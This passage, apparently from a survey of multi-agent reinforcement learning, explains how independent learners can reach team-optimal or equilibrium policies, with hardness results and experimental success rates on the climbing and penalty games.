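Turn-taking did worse than simultaneous learning when it started badly. Each agent had only one turn, and the payoffs suggest what went wrong with the uniformly random start. Against a partner that opens doors at random, agent 1's best reply is to listen at every step. Agent 2's best reply to that is to listen twice and open a door if the two sounds agree. While agent 1 keeps listening, this pair of policies has an expected return of

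$$-4 + 0.7225 \times 9 - 0.0225 \times 101 - 0.255 \times 2 = -0.28$$

which is a relative error of 1.05. One more turn for agent 1 would have brought the team to 5.19. The best fixed sequence is to listen three times, so agents that start from it are already one turn ahead.

The agents can learn this fixed sequence without a central planner if they share their action sets and random seeds beforehand. Each agent can then reproduce the others' exploratory choices and learn values for joint actions, even though it cannot see what the others do. This works only because the sequence ignores observations, which come from the environment and cannot be reproduced from a partner's seed.

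### Reaching the team optimum in phases

*Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) proves that independent learners can reach the team optimum if every agent sees the state, even if they don't see each other's actions. An earlier method, distributed Q-learning, has a similar guarantee only when transitions and rewards are deterministic.

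Time runs in phases whose lengths are the same for all agents.

1. During a phase, each agent keeps a baseline policy, which maps states to actions, and departs from it at random a small fraction of the time.
2. It runs Q-learning from a fresh start. No agent changes its baseline policy, so each faces an ordinary MDP, and its estimates are close to the true values if the phase is long enough.
3. At the end of the phase, it works out its best replies and gives its baseline policy a score, the sum of the estimated returns over all states.
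4. It compares the score with an aspiration level, which is the best score from a recent window of phases, less a small tolerance.
5. If the score reaches that level, the agent picks a random new policy with a very small probability $e_1$. Otherwise it does so with a larger probability $e_2$.

When an agent that has reached its aspiration level does not experiment, it keeps its policy if that policy is already a best reply. Otherwise, it keeps its policy with some probability and switches to a best reply the rest of the time. This inertia stops two agents from switching back and forth in step. In the game where either match earns 10, if two agents at (a0, b1) both switched, they would move to (a1, b0) and could keep mismatching forever.

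The common reward helps the agents experiment together. If the team's return drops from 10 to 2, every agent's score falls in the same phase, so they all raise their rate of experimentation at once, without a signal or a shared random seed.

For an idealized version in which the agents always know their best replies and whether the team is at its optimum, Yongacoglu and colleagues derive a simple bound. Let $|\Pi_i|$ be the number of deterministic policies available to agent $i$. In the long run, the fraction of phases in which the team plays an optimal joint policy is at least

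$$1 - \frac{\sum_i e_1}{\sum_i e_1 + \prod_i (e_2/|\Pi_i|)}$$

The sum limits how often the team leaves the optimum, and the product is the chance that all agents pick the right policies at once by luck. With two agents that have two policies each, $e_1 = 0.001$ and $e_2 = 0.5$, the bound is 97%. With ten states and two actions, each agent has 1,024 policies, and both agents pick the right ones by luck about once in 4.2 million phases. A guarantee of 90% then requires an $e_1$ of about one in 75 million. Best replies may bring the team to the optimum much sooner, but the theorem does not rely on them.

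The full algorithm approximates the idealized one. Suppose some sequence of joint actions can lead from any state to any other. Then for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the agents play a team-optimal policy in late phases with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, provided that $e_1$ is small enough and the phases and the window are long enough. The team still leaves the optimum occasionally, because experimentation never stops. If the agents are given in advance an aspiration level that only team-optimal policies reach, they can gradually reduce $e_1$ to zero and converge with probability 1.

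Yongacoglu and colleagues simulated a task with two states, one team-optimal joint policy and three worse equilibria. One version of the algorithm, run with phases of 10,000 steps, played the optimal policy in 64% of phases when $e_1 = 0.05$ and in 97% when $e_1 = 0.001$.

They leave partial observability as an open problem. Their proof treats each agent's problem as an MDP whose states every agent observes, but agents in a Dec-POMDP generally do not all observe the state. Planning in a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete even with the full model, so no similar algorithm could be efficient on every task.

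### Potential games

Many convergence proofs for independent learners apply to a class of games that includes all teams. A game is a potential game if there is a single function $\Phi$ of the joint policy such that, whenever one agent changes its policy, that agent's expected return changes by exactly as much as $\Phi$ does:

$$V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

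Here $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all the other agents. When all agents share a reward, every $V_i$ equals the team's expected return $J$, so $\Phi = J$ satisfies the definition.

A game can also have a potential when the agents' rewards differ. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting always gains 1, so the number of defectors is a potential. It is highest when both defect, even though both players would do better if both cooperated. A potential therefore shows where individual improvements lead, which may not be good for the group. In a team, the potential is the team's return, so each agent's improvement also benefits the team.

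Every improvement by one agent raises $\Phi$, so improvements made one at a time cannot cycle. The joint policy with the highest $\Phi$ is always a Nash equilibrium, but a process that only increases $\Phi$ can stop at an equilibrium with a lower $\Phi$, such as (a1, b1).

### Learning with finite history windows

The phase method needs agents that see the state, and gradient ascent guarantees only a local optimum, which may not be an equilibrium. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that independent learners can reach an approximate equilibrium under partial observability. The proof assumes that the rewards have a potential at every step, which is true when all agents receive the same reward. It also assumes that each agent has its own part of the state, with independent transitions, observations and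 starting states, though rewards can depend on all the states and actions. These assumptions allow Goldman and Zilberstein's problem of two robots trying to meet on a grid, even if a robot is unsure of its own position, but they exclude the tiger problem.

When agents have separate dynamics, a partner's learning can change an agent's rewards but not its observations, so what the agent learns about its own transitions stays valid throughout training. The agent can also compute a belief about its own part of the state without knowing its partners' policies, which is impossible in a general Dec-POMDP.

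An agent's best policy may still depend on its whole history, so Jordan and Kamgarpour add an assumption called filter stability. Under this assumption, updating any two beliefs about the state with the same action and observation leaves them at most $1-\rho$ times as far apart as before, for some fixed $\rho > 0$. Distance here is half the sum of the absolute differences between the beliefs' probabilities. With $\rho = 0.2$, even the largest possible distance, 1, falls to at most about 0.11 after ten steps.

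This holds when the state mixes well and the observations are noisy. It fails when the state doesn't change, as in the tiger problem while both agents listen. Suppose one belief puts the tiger on the left with probability 0.97 and another with probability 0.85. After a sound from the right, these probabilities become 0.85 and 0.5, so the distance between them grows from 0.12 to 0.35.

If old beliefs fade, an agent can base its actions on a window of its last $m$ observations and the actions between them. Treating each agent's window as its state gives an ordinary Markov game. For rewards between 0 and 1, Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that expected returns in this window game differ from those in the original by at most

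$$\epsilon_m = 4H^2(1-\rho)^{m-1}$$

An exact Nash equilibrium of the window game is then an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game, in which no agent can gain more than $2\epsilon_m$ by switching policy, even to one that uses its full history. For $H = 100$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $m = 20$, the error $2\epsilon_m$ is about 0.15, while returns can be as high as 100. With two actions and two observations, an agent has about $5 \times 10^{11}$ windows of this length, compared with $8 \times 10^{59}$ full histories at the last step.

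### The algorithm and its guarantee

All agents start with uniformly random policies and then repeat the following steps $K$ times.

1. Each agent keeps its policy fixed for $T$ episodes, except that it takes a random action with a small probability at each step.
2. From its own record, it estimates how often each window follows another after a given action, and the average reward for each window and action.
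3. It works backwards from the last step to estimate the value of each action under its current policy:

$$\hat{Q}_t(w,a) = \hat{r}_t(w,a) + \sum_{w'} \hat{P}_t(w' \mid w,a) \sum_{a'} \pi_{t+1}(a' \mid w')\, \hat{Q}_{t+1}(w',a')$$

4. It moves its policy a small step $\eta$ towards the action with the highest estimate:

$$\pi_t(a \mid w) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\pi_t(a \mid w) + \eta\,\mathbf{1}[a = \arg\max_b \hat{Q}_t(w,b)]$$

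The small step serves the same purpose as inertia in the phase method. If all agents moved fully to their best replies at once, they could cycle forever. With small steps, the agents' simultaneous changes interfere little, and each round raises the potential, up to a small error from the windows.

The agents do not communicate or share random numbers, but they agree beforehand to run the same algorithm on the same schedule. Under these conditions and two more described below, with probability at least $1-\delta$ one of the $K$ joint policies is a Nash equilibrium to within $\epsilon$. The number of samples and the computing time are at most of the order of

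$$\left(\frac{\kappa N H A O}{\beta\epsilon}\right)^{O(\rho^{-1}\log(A/(\beta\epsilon)))} \log(1/\delta)$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents, and $A$ and $O$ are the largest numbers of actions and observations that any agent has. The exponent contains a logarithm, which makes the bound quasi-polynomial. At $n = 1{,}000$, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$, while $n^3$ is $10^9$ and $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$. The number of agents appears only in the base, so the bound does not grow exponentially with it. Jordan and Kamgarpour contrast this with an earlier quasi-polynomial result for cooperative games, which requires agents to share information and has a bound exponential in their number.

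The constants $\beta$ and $\kappa$ come from the two further assumptions. Every observation must have a probability of at least $\beta$ in every state, which agents can ensure by adding noise to their own observations. The constant $\kappa$ limits how much more often an agent's best reply would visit a window than the agent's next policy does. Because $\kappa$ depends on how the algorithm runs, it is hard to know in advance whether it is small. Jordan and Kamgarpour name this as a limitation and leave open which games have a small $\kappa$.

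Jordan and Kamgarpour believe theirs is the first work on provable independent learning in partially observable Markov games. Peshkin and colleagues' theorem is older and doesn't assume separate dynamics or fading beliefs, but the local optimum it guarantees may not be an equilibrium. Neither theorem guarantees the team optimum. The game with payoffs of 10 and 2 has only one state, so it meets the conditions on dynamics, beliefs and observations, and (a1, b1) is an exact equilibrium of it.

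### Hardness when rewards differ

Without a potential, independent learners may not reach even an equilibrium. Many results for general rewards concern regret, which is what the best single policy would have earned over many episodes against the same partners, minus what the agent earned. If every agent's average regret falls towards zero, the distribution of the joint policies they have played approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over joint policies from which no agent gains by committing in advance to a policy of its own. Simple independent algorithms achieve this convergence in one-state games.

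*Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee every agent no regret in general-sum Markov games when all agents run it independently, even if every agent sees the state.

| Players | Policies the algorithm produces | What no algorithm can do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
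| Two | Depend on the current state only | Ensure low regret in polynomial time | PPAD ≠ P |
| Three | May depend on history | Ensure low regret in polynomial time | PPAD ⊄ RP |
| Many, in an unknown game | Any | Ensure low regret without a number of queries exponential in the number of players | None |

PPAD is a class of search problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player payoff table. Most theorists believe that some problems in PPAD can't be solved in polynomial time. RP is a class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time. The first two results hold even if one central algorithm knows the whole game and computes all the policies, as long as the players make their random choices independently.

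The proof for two players starts from a payoff table whose Nash equilibrium is hard to compute. Foster and colleagues build a Markov game in which the players play the game in this table many times per episode and the state records their latest actions. Suppose an algorithm produces $T$ joint policies with low regret for both players. If none of these policies ever played close to a Nash equilibrium of the table, a player could infer from the first few rounds of an episode which of the $T$ policies was in use, then play a best reply for the rest. This single policy would earn the player much more than the algorithm's policies did, which contradicts low regret. At least one of the $T$ policies must therefore play an approximate equilibrium at some step, and checking every step of every policy will find it. An efficient low-regret algorithm would thus give an efficient way to compute an approximate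 equilibrium of the table, which is the hard problem.

If policies can depend on history, the other player might detect such a deviation and punish it. Foster and colleagues therefore add a third player who advises the other two and earns whatever the advised player would gain by following the advice. The others cannot push this adviser's expected reward below zero, so they cannot deter it by threatening punishment.

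These results do not extend to two or three agents with a common reward, because a planner can then solve the game as an MDP over joint actions in polynomial time. If the agents repeat the optimal joint policy, each has zero regret, because none could earn more by changing its own policy. The proof also relies on Nash equilibria being hard to find in a payoff table, but when the payoffs are common, the largest entry is always a Nash equilibrium.

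Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (September 2026) extended the hardness result to discounted games in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*. They rely on a stronger assumption, that solving PPAD problems takes nearly exponential time. Under this assumption, for every fixed discount factor, independent learners with general rewards cannot find a coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time if the permitted error shrinks polynomially with the size of the game.

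They also give an algorithm that comes close to this limit without shared random numbers. Each agent sees the state and runs a separate learner for every state and step of the episode. Learners at early steps use lower learning rates, so the states that learners at later steps face change slowly. For a horizon of $H$, the error after $T$ episodes is proportional to $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 22 times as many episodes when $H = 1$, and 20 billion times as many when $H = 10$.

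Discounting limits the problem because rewards after step $L$ contribute at most $\gamma^L/(1-\gamma)$, which the agents can ignore once $L$ is large enough. The required $L$ grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy, so the total complexity is quasi-polynomial. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a permitted error of 0.01, however, $L$ is already 66.

In the simpler version, each agent learns the exact value of all its actions after every episode. In the other version, each agent sees only its own states, actions and costs, and the proof then requires the agents to reach every state often enough. Yorulmaz and colleagues place no restriction on the rewards, so the algorithm also works for teams. However, a coarse correlated equilibrium can be poor for a team, as when the agents always play (a1, b1).

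### Common random numbers

The hardness results depend on the players choosing their policies independently. Foster and colleagues note that the problem becomes essentially trivial if the players may share random bits. In V-learning, an earlier algorithm, the agents learn independently for many episodes and use shared bits only when they later play. The bits select the same points in the learning history for every agent, and the resulting joint policy is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

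Even agents on the same team have to share one random choice of past episode. Suppose A and B play the game where either match earns 10, and they have played (a0, b0) in half of their past episodes and (a1, b1) in the other half. If both return to the same randomly chosen episode, they earn 10. If each picks an episode separately, they match only half the time and earn 5 on average.

A team can sometimes coordinate using its shared reward in place of random bits. If agents hold their policies fixed for blocks of equal length and then return to the block with the highest average reward, they all choose the same block because they received the same rewards. If each agent's reward were drawn separately, they might choose different blocks.

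## Experiments in small games whose best answer is known

The theorems about independent learners do not establish how often these learners reach the best equilibrium rather than a worse one. Researchers have measured this in games small enough to write out in full, where the best joint action is known before learning starts. Most of these tests use two games that Claus and Boutilier introduced, or variations on them.

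### The climbing and penalty games

Both games have one state and two agents, and each agent chooses a, b or c. The climbing game has these rewards:

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1: c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In the penalty game, $k$ is zero or negative:

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
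|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 10 | 0 | $k$ |
| **Agent 1: b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: c** | $k$ | 0 | 10 |

In the climbing game, (a, a) is team-optimal and (b, b) is a worse equilibrium. The pair (c, c) is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 can raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to b. The penalty game has two team-optimal joint actions, (a, a) and (c, c), and a worse equilibrium at (b, b).

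Suppose agent 2 in the climbing game chooses uniformly at random, as learners roughly do at first. Agent 1's actions then earn on average

$$\text{a: } \frac{11-30+0}{3} = -6.33, \qquad \text{b: } \frac{-30+7+6}{3} = -5.67, \qquad \text{c: } \frac{0+0+5}{3} = 1.67$$

Action a belongs to the best pair but looks worst to agent 1. The game is not quite symmetric. Agent 2's averages for a, b and c are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, so b looks worst to agent 2, but both agents prefer c. In the penalty game, a and c average $(10+k)/3$ and b averages $2/3$, so b looks best whenever $k$ is below −8.

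In *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, Wei and Luke (2016) call this problem relative overgeneralization. Agents prefer a worse equilibrium because their own actions in it do better against arbitrary partner actions. The term comes from Wiegand's work on evolutionary algorithms, which found that a worse solution can attract agents even when they choose their actions with a lot of randomness. In the climbing game, a uniformly random partner makes c look good.

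Wei and Luke add that the problem needs at least three actions per agent. With a common reward and only two actions, a uniformly random partner cannot mislead both agents. Suppose (a, a) is a better pair than (b, b). Agent 1 would prefer b if $R(b,a)+R(b,b) > R(a,a)+R(a,b)$, and agent 2 would prefer b if $R(a,b)+R(b,b) > R(a,a)+R(b,a)$. Adding the two inequalities gives $R(b,b) > R(a,a)$, which contradicts the assumption.

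The cause lies in what an independent learner stores. Fulda and Ventura, in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, write its value for an action as an average over joint actions:

$$Q_i(a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \Pr(\mathbf{a} \mid a_i)\, Q_i(\mathbf{a})$$

Agent 1's single entry for a averages the 11 and the −30, weighted by how often agent 2's action produced each. If agent 2 plays only a or c, then a is agent 1's best action only when agent 2 plays a more than 31% of the time. If agent 2 plays only a or b, that threshold rises to 73%. In a similar game that Garrido-Merchán works through, two independent Q-learners converge to the worst equilibrium and receive 4 instead of 10.

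### From the safe action to a worse equilibrium

Claus and Boutilier tracked independent learners in the climbing game as their exploration decreased. The agents almost certainly began by playing (c, c). Agent 1 then learned that b gave a higher reward than c as long as agent 2 kept playing c, so the pair moved to (b, c), for a reward of 6. Agent 2 then switched to b, which raised the reward to 7, and the agents stayed at (b, b).

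Each of these steps can happen only once exploration has fallen far enough. Suppose agent 2 plays c but takes a uniformly random action with probability $\varepsilon$. Agent 1 then receives an average reward of $6 - 11.67\varepsilon$ from b and $5 - 3.33\varepsilon$ from c, so b is better only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.12. Similarly, agent 2's move to b increases the average reward only if agent 1's exploration rate is below 0.08.

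No such path leads from (b, b) to (a, a). If only one agent switches to a, it earns −30. If both agents play b and explore at a rate of 0.1, a partner plays a in one round in 30, and trying a earns −27.6 on average. Less exploration lowers this average further.

In the penalty game, Claus and Boutilier varied $k$ from 0 to −100 and ran 100 trials for each value. Larger penalties made the agents less likely to reach one of the two best equilibria. They plotted this result for joint-action learners and reported the same pattern for independent learners.

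They also tried to make joint-action learners more optimistic. In one version, agents valued each action as if the partner would always play the action that best matched it. These agents did badly in the penalty game with $k = -10$, because a and c then look equally good and the agents have no basis for choosing between them. When the agents also took into account how likely the partner was to play the matching action, they reached a best equilibrium every time. An independent learner cannot use this method directly, because it does not see what its partner plays.

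### Five obstacles

Matignon and colleagues identify five problems that can stop independent learners from coordinating.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-selection | Several joint actions are optimal, but mixtures of them are not | One agent plays a and the other c in the penalty game |
| Non-stationarity | Partners change their policies as they learn | Agent 1 moves from c to b in the climbing game |
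| Stochasticity | The game itself is random | The same joint action pays 14 or 0 |
| Alter-exploration | A partner's exploration changes the rewards | At (a, a), agent 2 tries b and both receive −30 |
| Shadowed equilibria | Leaving a good equilibrium alone can cost more than leaving another joint action | (c, c) shadows (a, a) in the climbing game |

In the last problem, a joint action shadows an equilibrium, meaning that the worst payoff when one agent deviates from the equilibrium is lower than the worst payoff when one agent deviates from the joint action. In the climbing game, (c, c) shadows both (a, a) and (b, b), because a single agent's deviation from either equilibrium can yield −30, while the worst deviation from (c, c) yields 0.

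Alter-exploration gets worse as the team grows. At the exploration rate of 0.1 used earlier, the chance that at least one agent explores at a given step rises from 19% with two agents to 65% with ten. Keeping that chance at 10% would limit each of ten agents to exploring about 1% of the time, which would make the search for good joint actions much slower.

Fulda and Ventura prove that a team of Q-learners behaves optimally if each agent has learned a best reply, no shadowing hides the best joint action, and there is only one best joint action. These conditions are not necessary. The penalty game with $k = 0$, for example, has two optima, yet learners usually settle on one of them without any special mechanism.

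### Optimism about the partner

A simple remedy for shadowing is to ignore bad results, on the assumption that they were the partner's fault and that the partner will learn. Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, built distributed Q-learning on this idea. With $y$ as the fresh estimate of the return, as in ordinary Q-learning, the update is

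$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \max\big(Q_i(s,a_i),\; y\big)$$

In the climbing game, agent 1's estimates rise to 11, 7 and 5 for a, b and c, and agent 2's to 11, 7 and 6, so both agents choose a. A partner's exploration can't change this choice, because a reward of −30 leaves the estimates unchanged.

A second rule handles ties by having an agent change its policy only when its current action no longer has the highest estimate. Suppose the agents in the penalty game play (a, a) before (c, c). Because the reward is shared, both receive 10 in the same round, which is more than either has seen before, so both switch to a. When (c, c) later also earns 10, the estimates for a and c tie, and both agents keep a as their policy.

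Lauer and Riedmiller's method finds an optimal joint policy in every cooperative Markov game with deterministic rewards and transitions, if the agents see the state and keep trying all joint actions. The agents' value estimates also have to start low, because an estimate that starts above every possible return never comes down. Matignon and colleagues therefore start them at the lowest reward in the game.

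### When the reward is random

Kapetanakis and Kudenko devised two random versions of the climbing game. In the partly random version, (b, b) pays 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of 7, and nothing else changes. In the fully random version, every joint action has two equally likely rewards:

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 10 or 12 | 5 or −65 | 8 or −8 |
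| **Agent 1: b** | 5 or −65 | 14 or 0 | 12 or 0 |
| **Agent 1: c** | 5 or −5 | 5 or −5 | 10 or 0 |

Each cell has the same mean as before, so the problem is the same in all three games for a planner that knows the means, and it picks (a, a). In distributed Q-learning, however, the estimate for b rises to 14 after one lucky draw and stays there, above the estimate of 11 or 12 for a.

Other independent learners face the same difficulty. Suppose that in one game, action b earns 14 if the partner cooperates and 0 otherwise, and the partner currently cooperates half the time. In another game, b earns 14 or 0 with equal probability whatever the partner does. An independent learner that plays b receives rewards with the same distribution in both games, so it cannot tell which game it is in. In the first, the team could earn 14 every round, so the learner should keep playing b while its partner learns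 to cooperate. In the second, b never averages more than 7. A joint-action learner could distinguish the games after a few rounds, because it sees whether the 14s coincide with a particular partner action.

### Three ways to temper optimism

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, reduces the weight of bad results instead of ignoring them. It uses a learning rate $\alpha$ for increases and a smaller rate $\beta$ for decreases:

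$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \begin{cases} Q_i(s,a_i) + \alpha\,(y - Q_i(s,a_i)) & \text{if } y \ge Q_i(s,a_i) \\ Q_i(s,a_i) + \beta\,(y - Q_i(s,a_i)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Setting $\beta = \alpha$ gives ordinary Q-learning, and setting $\beta = 0$ removes all decreases. In a one-state game with a partner whose behaviour is fixed, an estimate settles around the value where average increases and decreases cancel:

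$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\max(r-Q,0)] = \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\max(Q-r,0)]$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.01$ and a uniformly random partner, the condition for action $a$ in the original climbing game is $0.1(11-Q) = 0.01[(Q+30)+Q]$, so $Q = 6.67$. The table compares agent 1's values under three ways of scoring an action.

| Scoring rule | Version of the climbing game | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
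| Average reward | All three | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| Highest reward | Original | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Highest reward | Partly random | 11 | 14 | 5 |
| Highest reward | Fully random | 12 | 14 | 10 |
| Hysteretic | Original | 6.67 | 4.76 | 4.17 |
| Hysteretic | Partly random | 6.67 | 6.13 | 4.17 |
| Hysteretic | Fully random | 7.03 | 8.33 | 6.67 |

Under hysteretic scoring, action a ranks first in the original game and only narrowly first in the partly random one, while b ranks first when all rewards are random. In the last case, agent 2's highest value is 9.17, for c, so neither agent starts by favouring a.

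Lenient learners change their optimism over time. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, reason that an agent should excuse low rewards early on, when its partner is still choosing almost at random, and take them seriously later. In Wei and Luke's version, LMRL2, each action has its own temperature $T(a)$. It starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% each time the agent chooses that action. The agent always learns from a reward at or above its current estimate, and learns from a lower one with probability

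$$1 - e^{-1/(\theta\, T(a))}$$

With $\theta = 1$, this is 2% at the starting temperature of 50, 39% at 2, and 86% at 0.5. An action's temperature falls from 50 to 2 after the learner has chosen it about 640 times.

Panait and colleagues describe the effect of this in one run of the fully random game. After some lucky draws, both agents came to value b at nearly 14 and kept choosing it. That lowered b's temperature, so they began to count its low rewards, and their estimates of b fell. They then tried other actions. The temperature of a was still high, so they ignored most of its penalties while its high rewards raised their estimates of it, and both agents settled on a.

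A further approach uses how often the highest reward occurs. The frequency maximum Q-value method (FMQ), by Kapetanakis and Kudenko, adds a bonus to an action's estimate when choosing. The bonus is the highest reward so far from that action, times how often the action has earned it, times a fixed weight. Recursive FMQ, by Matignon and colleagues, moves between the ordinary estimate $Q$ and the optimistic one $Q_{\max}$ according to the frequency $F$:

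$$E(a) = (1-F(a))\,Q(a) + F(a)\,Q_{\max}(a)$$

This uses the frequency of the highest reward to distinguish lucky draws from a cooperative partner. The highest reward becomes more frequent as a partner settles on the right action, whereas a reward decided by a coin toss keeps coming half the time. In the partly random game, if both agents always play b, the score of b is $0.5 \times 7 + 0.5 \times 14 = 10.5$. If both always play a, the score of a is 11, because the highest reward comes every time.

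### Success rates

Matignon and colleagues compared these methods over 500 trials of 1,000 to 5,000 rounds each. A trial succeeded if the agents' highest-valued actions at the end formed an optimal joint action. A dash means they did not run the test.

| Game | Ordinary Q-learning | WoLF-PHC | Distributed Q-learning | Hysteretic Q-learning | Recursive FMQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, $k=0$ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
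| Penalty, $k=-100$ | 97% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Climbing, original | 16% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Climbing, partly random | – | – | 7% | 82% | 100% |
| Climbing, fully random | – | – | – | 0% | 58% |

WoLF-PHC changes an agent's action probabilities slowly when the agent is doing well and quickly when it is doing badly. It has no mechanism against shadowing, and in these trials it never found an optimum in the climbing game or in the penalty game with $k = -100$. The success rate of distributed Q-learning drops from 100% to 7% when the payoff in a single cell becomes random. The hysteretic results follow the order in the previous table, although real partners act uniformly at random only at the beginning.

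Wei and Luke ran 10,000 trials of each game, with up to 15,000 rounds per trial. The table gives the number of successful trials. Matignon and colleagues later extended FMQ to create SOoN.

| Method | Penalty, $k=-10$ | Climbing | Partly random | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (LMRL2) | 9,999 | 9,999 | 9,930 | 9,016 |
| SOoN | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,995 | 8,723 |
| FMQ | 10,000 | 9,956 | 9,857 | 3,894 |
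| Hysteretic Q-learning | 10,000 | 10,000 | 7,454 | 2,558 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,821 | 3,874 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 9,997 | 1,661 | 1,820 | 1,763 |
| WoLF-PHC | 9,951 | 387 | 391 | 676 |

Ordinary Q-learning rarely succeeds in any of the three climbing games, and its success rate is about the same in each, because it estimates average rewards and these are the same in all three. The methods that find the optimum in the original game give extra weight to high rewards, which is why randomness affects them.

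Lenient learning does best in the fully random game but still fails in about a tenth of runs. Panait and colleagues' earlier version succeeded in 93.5% of runs there, compared with about 40% for FMQ. Some failures happen after the agents have found the optimum. In one run without a switch to greedy choice, Wei and Luke saw both agents value action a most highly after about 2,000 rounds, then abandon it for action c some 500 rounds later. They attribute this to exploration by one agent at a time. LMRL2 stops exploring and switches to greedy choice once its average temperature falls below 2. Wei and Luke added this rule to avoid numerical overflow and found that it also made such losses rarer.

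Random rewards cause the same problem in games with several steps. In a game by Boutilier, agent 1 first decides whether to take a safe reward or enter a stage where the agents must match their actions. Matignon and colleagues ran 200 trials with a mismatch penalty of −100. With a fixed safe reward of 7, distributed and hysteretic Q-learning always found the best policy, while ordinary Q-learning found it in 6% of trials. When the safe reward was randomly either 14 or 0, distributed Q-learning never found the best policy, and hysteretic Q-learning found it in 39% of trials. Optimistic agents overestimate the safe option because its reward is random, so they choose it too often.

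### Tuning, partners and team size

These games have only one state, which the agents can see, and the best joint action is known. A failure must therefore come from the way the agents learn together, not from missing sensor data, an unsuitable neural network or a poor reference solution. A success rate is harder to interpret, because Matignon and colleagues and Wei and Luke tuned the settings for each game by checking how often the agents found the known optimum, and that check isn't available in a new task.

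The settings matter a great deal. Ordinary Q-learning's 97% in the penalty game with $k = -100$ depends on how fast the temperature falls. Starting from 5,000, Matignon and colleagues multiplied it by a fixed factor every round:

| Factor per round | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success over 1,000 trials | 0% | 62% | 84% | 97% | 73% |

With a decay factor of 0.9, the temperature falls below 1 after about 80 rounds, before the agents have learned much. With 0.998, it is still about 12 when the trial ends after 3,000 rounds, so the agents are still choosing almost at random. For LMRL2, Wei and Luke set $\theta$ to 10 million in the original climbing game, 1,000 in the partly random one and 10 in the fully random one. The agents had to be less forgiving in more random games, but an agent has no advance information about how random its game is.

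Results for one method also depend on the partner using the same method. Wei and Luke paired LMRL2 with other learners that kept their default settings. In the original climbing game, it succeeded in 9,933 of 10,000 runs with distributed Q-learning, but in only 27 with ordinary Q-learning, 7 with hysteretic Q-learning and none with WoLF-PHC. In the fully random game, no mixed pair succeeded more than 25 times. The Dec-POMDP for each game is the same whichever learners are paired.

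Larger teams make noise harder to handle. Matignon and colleagues extended the penalty game to more agents. When every agent plays a or c, the team earns 10 if at least half play a, and −100 if some but fewer than half do. A similar combination of b and c earns a small reward, which is random in one version. In that version, ordinary Q-learning succeeded in 98% of trials with three agents, 6% with four and 10% with five. Recursive FMQ stayed above 90%, but the trials lengthened from 10,000 rounds with two agents to 80,000 with five.

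The ranking of the methods can change in other tasks. Matignon and colleagues also tested two predators hunting a randomly moving prey on a 10-by-10 grid, with a penalty of 50 for a collision or an unsupported attack. WoLF-PHC, which had failed in every trial of the climbing game, and hysteretic Q-learning both made around 40 captures per 1,000 steps. Distributed Q-learning made about 25, and ordinary Q-learning made the fewest. The number of agents alone does not determine the difficulty either. In a simulation with 270 small actuators that push an object across a surface, ordinary Q-learning got the object to its goal in about 20 steps after 300 trials, although three steps would be close to the best possible. At most 16 actuators can affect the object at once, so most of the team is irrelevant to any one decision.

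### The same failure with neural networks

Replacing the table with a neural network does not remove relative overgeneralization. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) reports total returns over 25 rounds, so the best joint action in the climbing game, worth 11 per round, earns 275. Independent actor-critic learners and independent PPO, another policy-gradient method, both earned exactly 175, the return from playing (b, b) every round. Independent deep Q-learning averaged 195. In the penalty game, all three earned the optimal 250 with no penalty but only 50 with penalties from −25 to −100, so they settled on (b, b). Ordinary tabular Q-learning did far better with a penalty of −100, but only with a carefully chosen temperature schedule.

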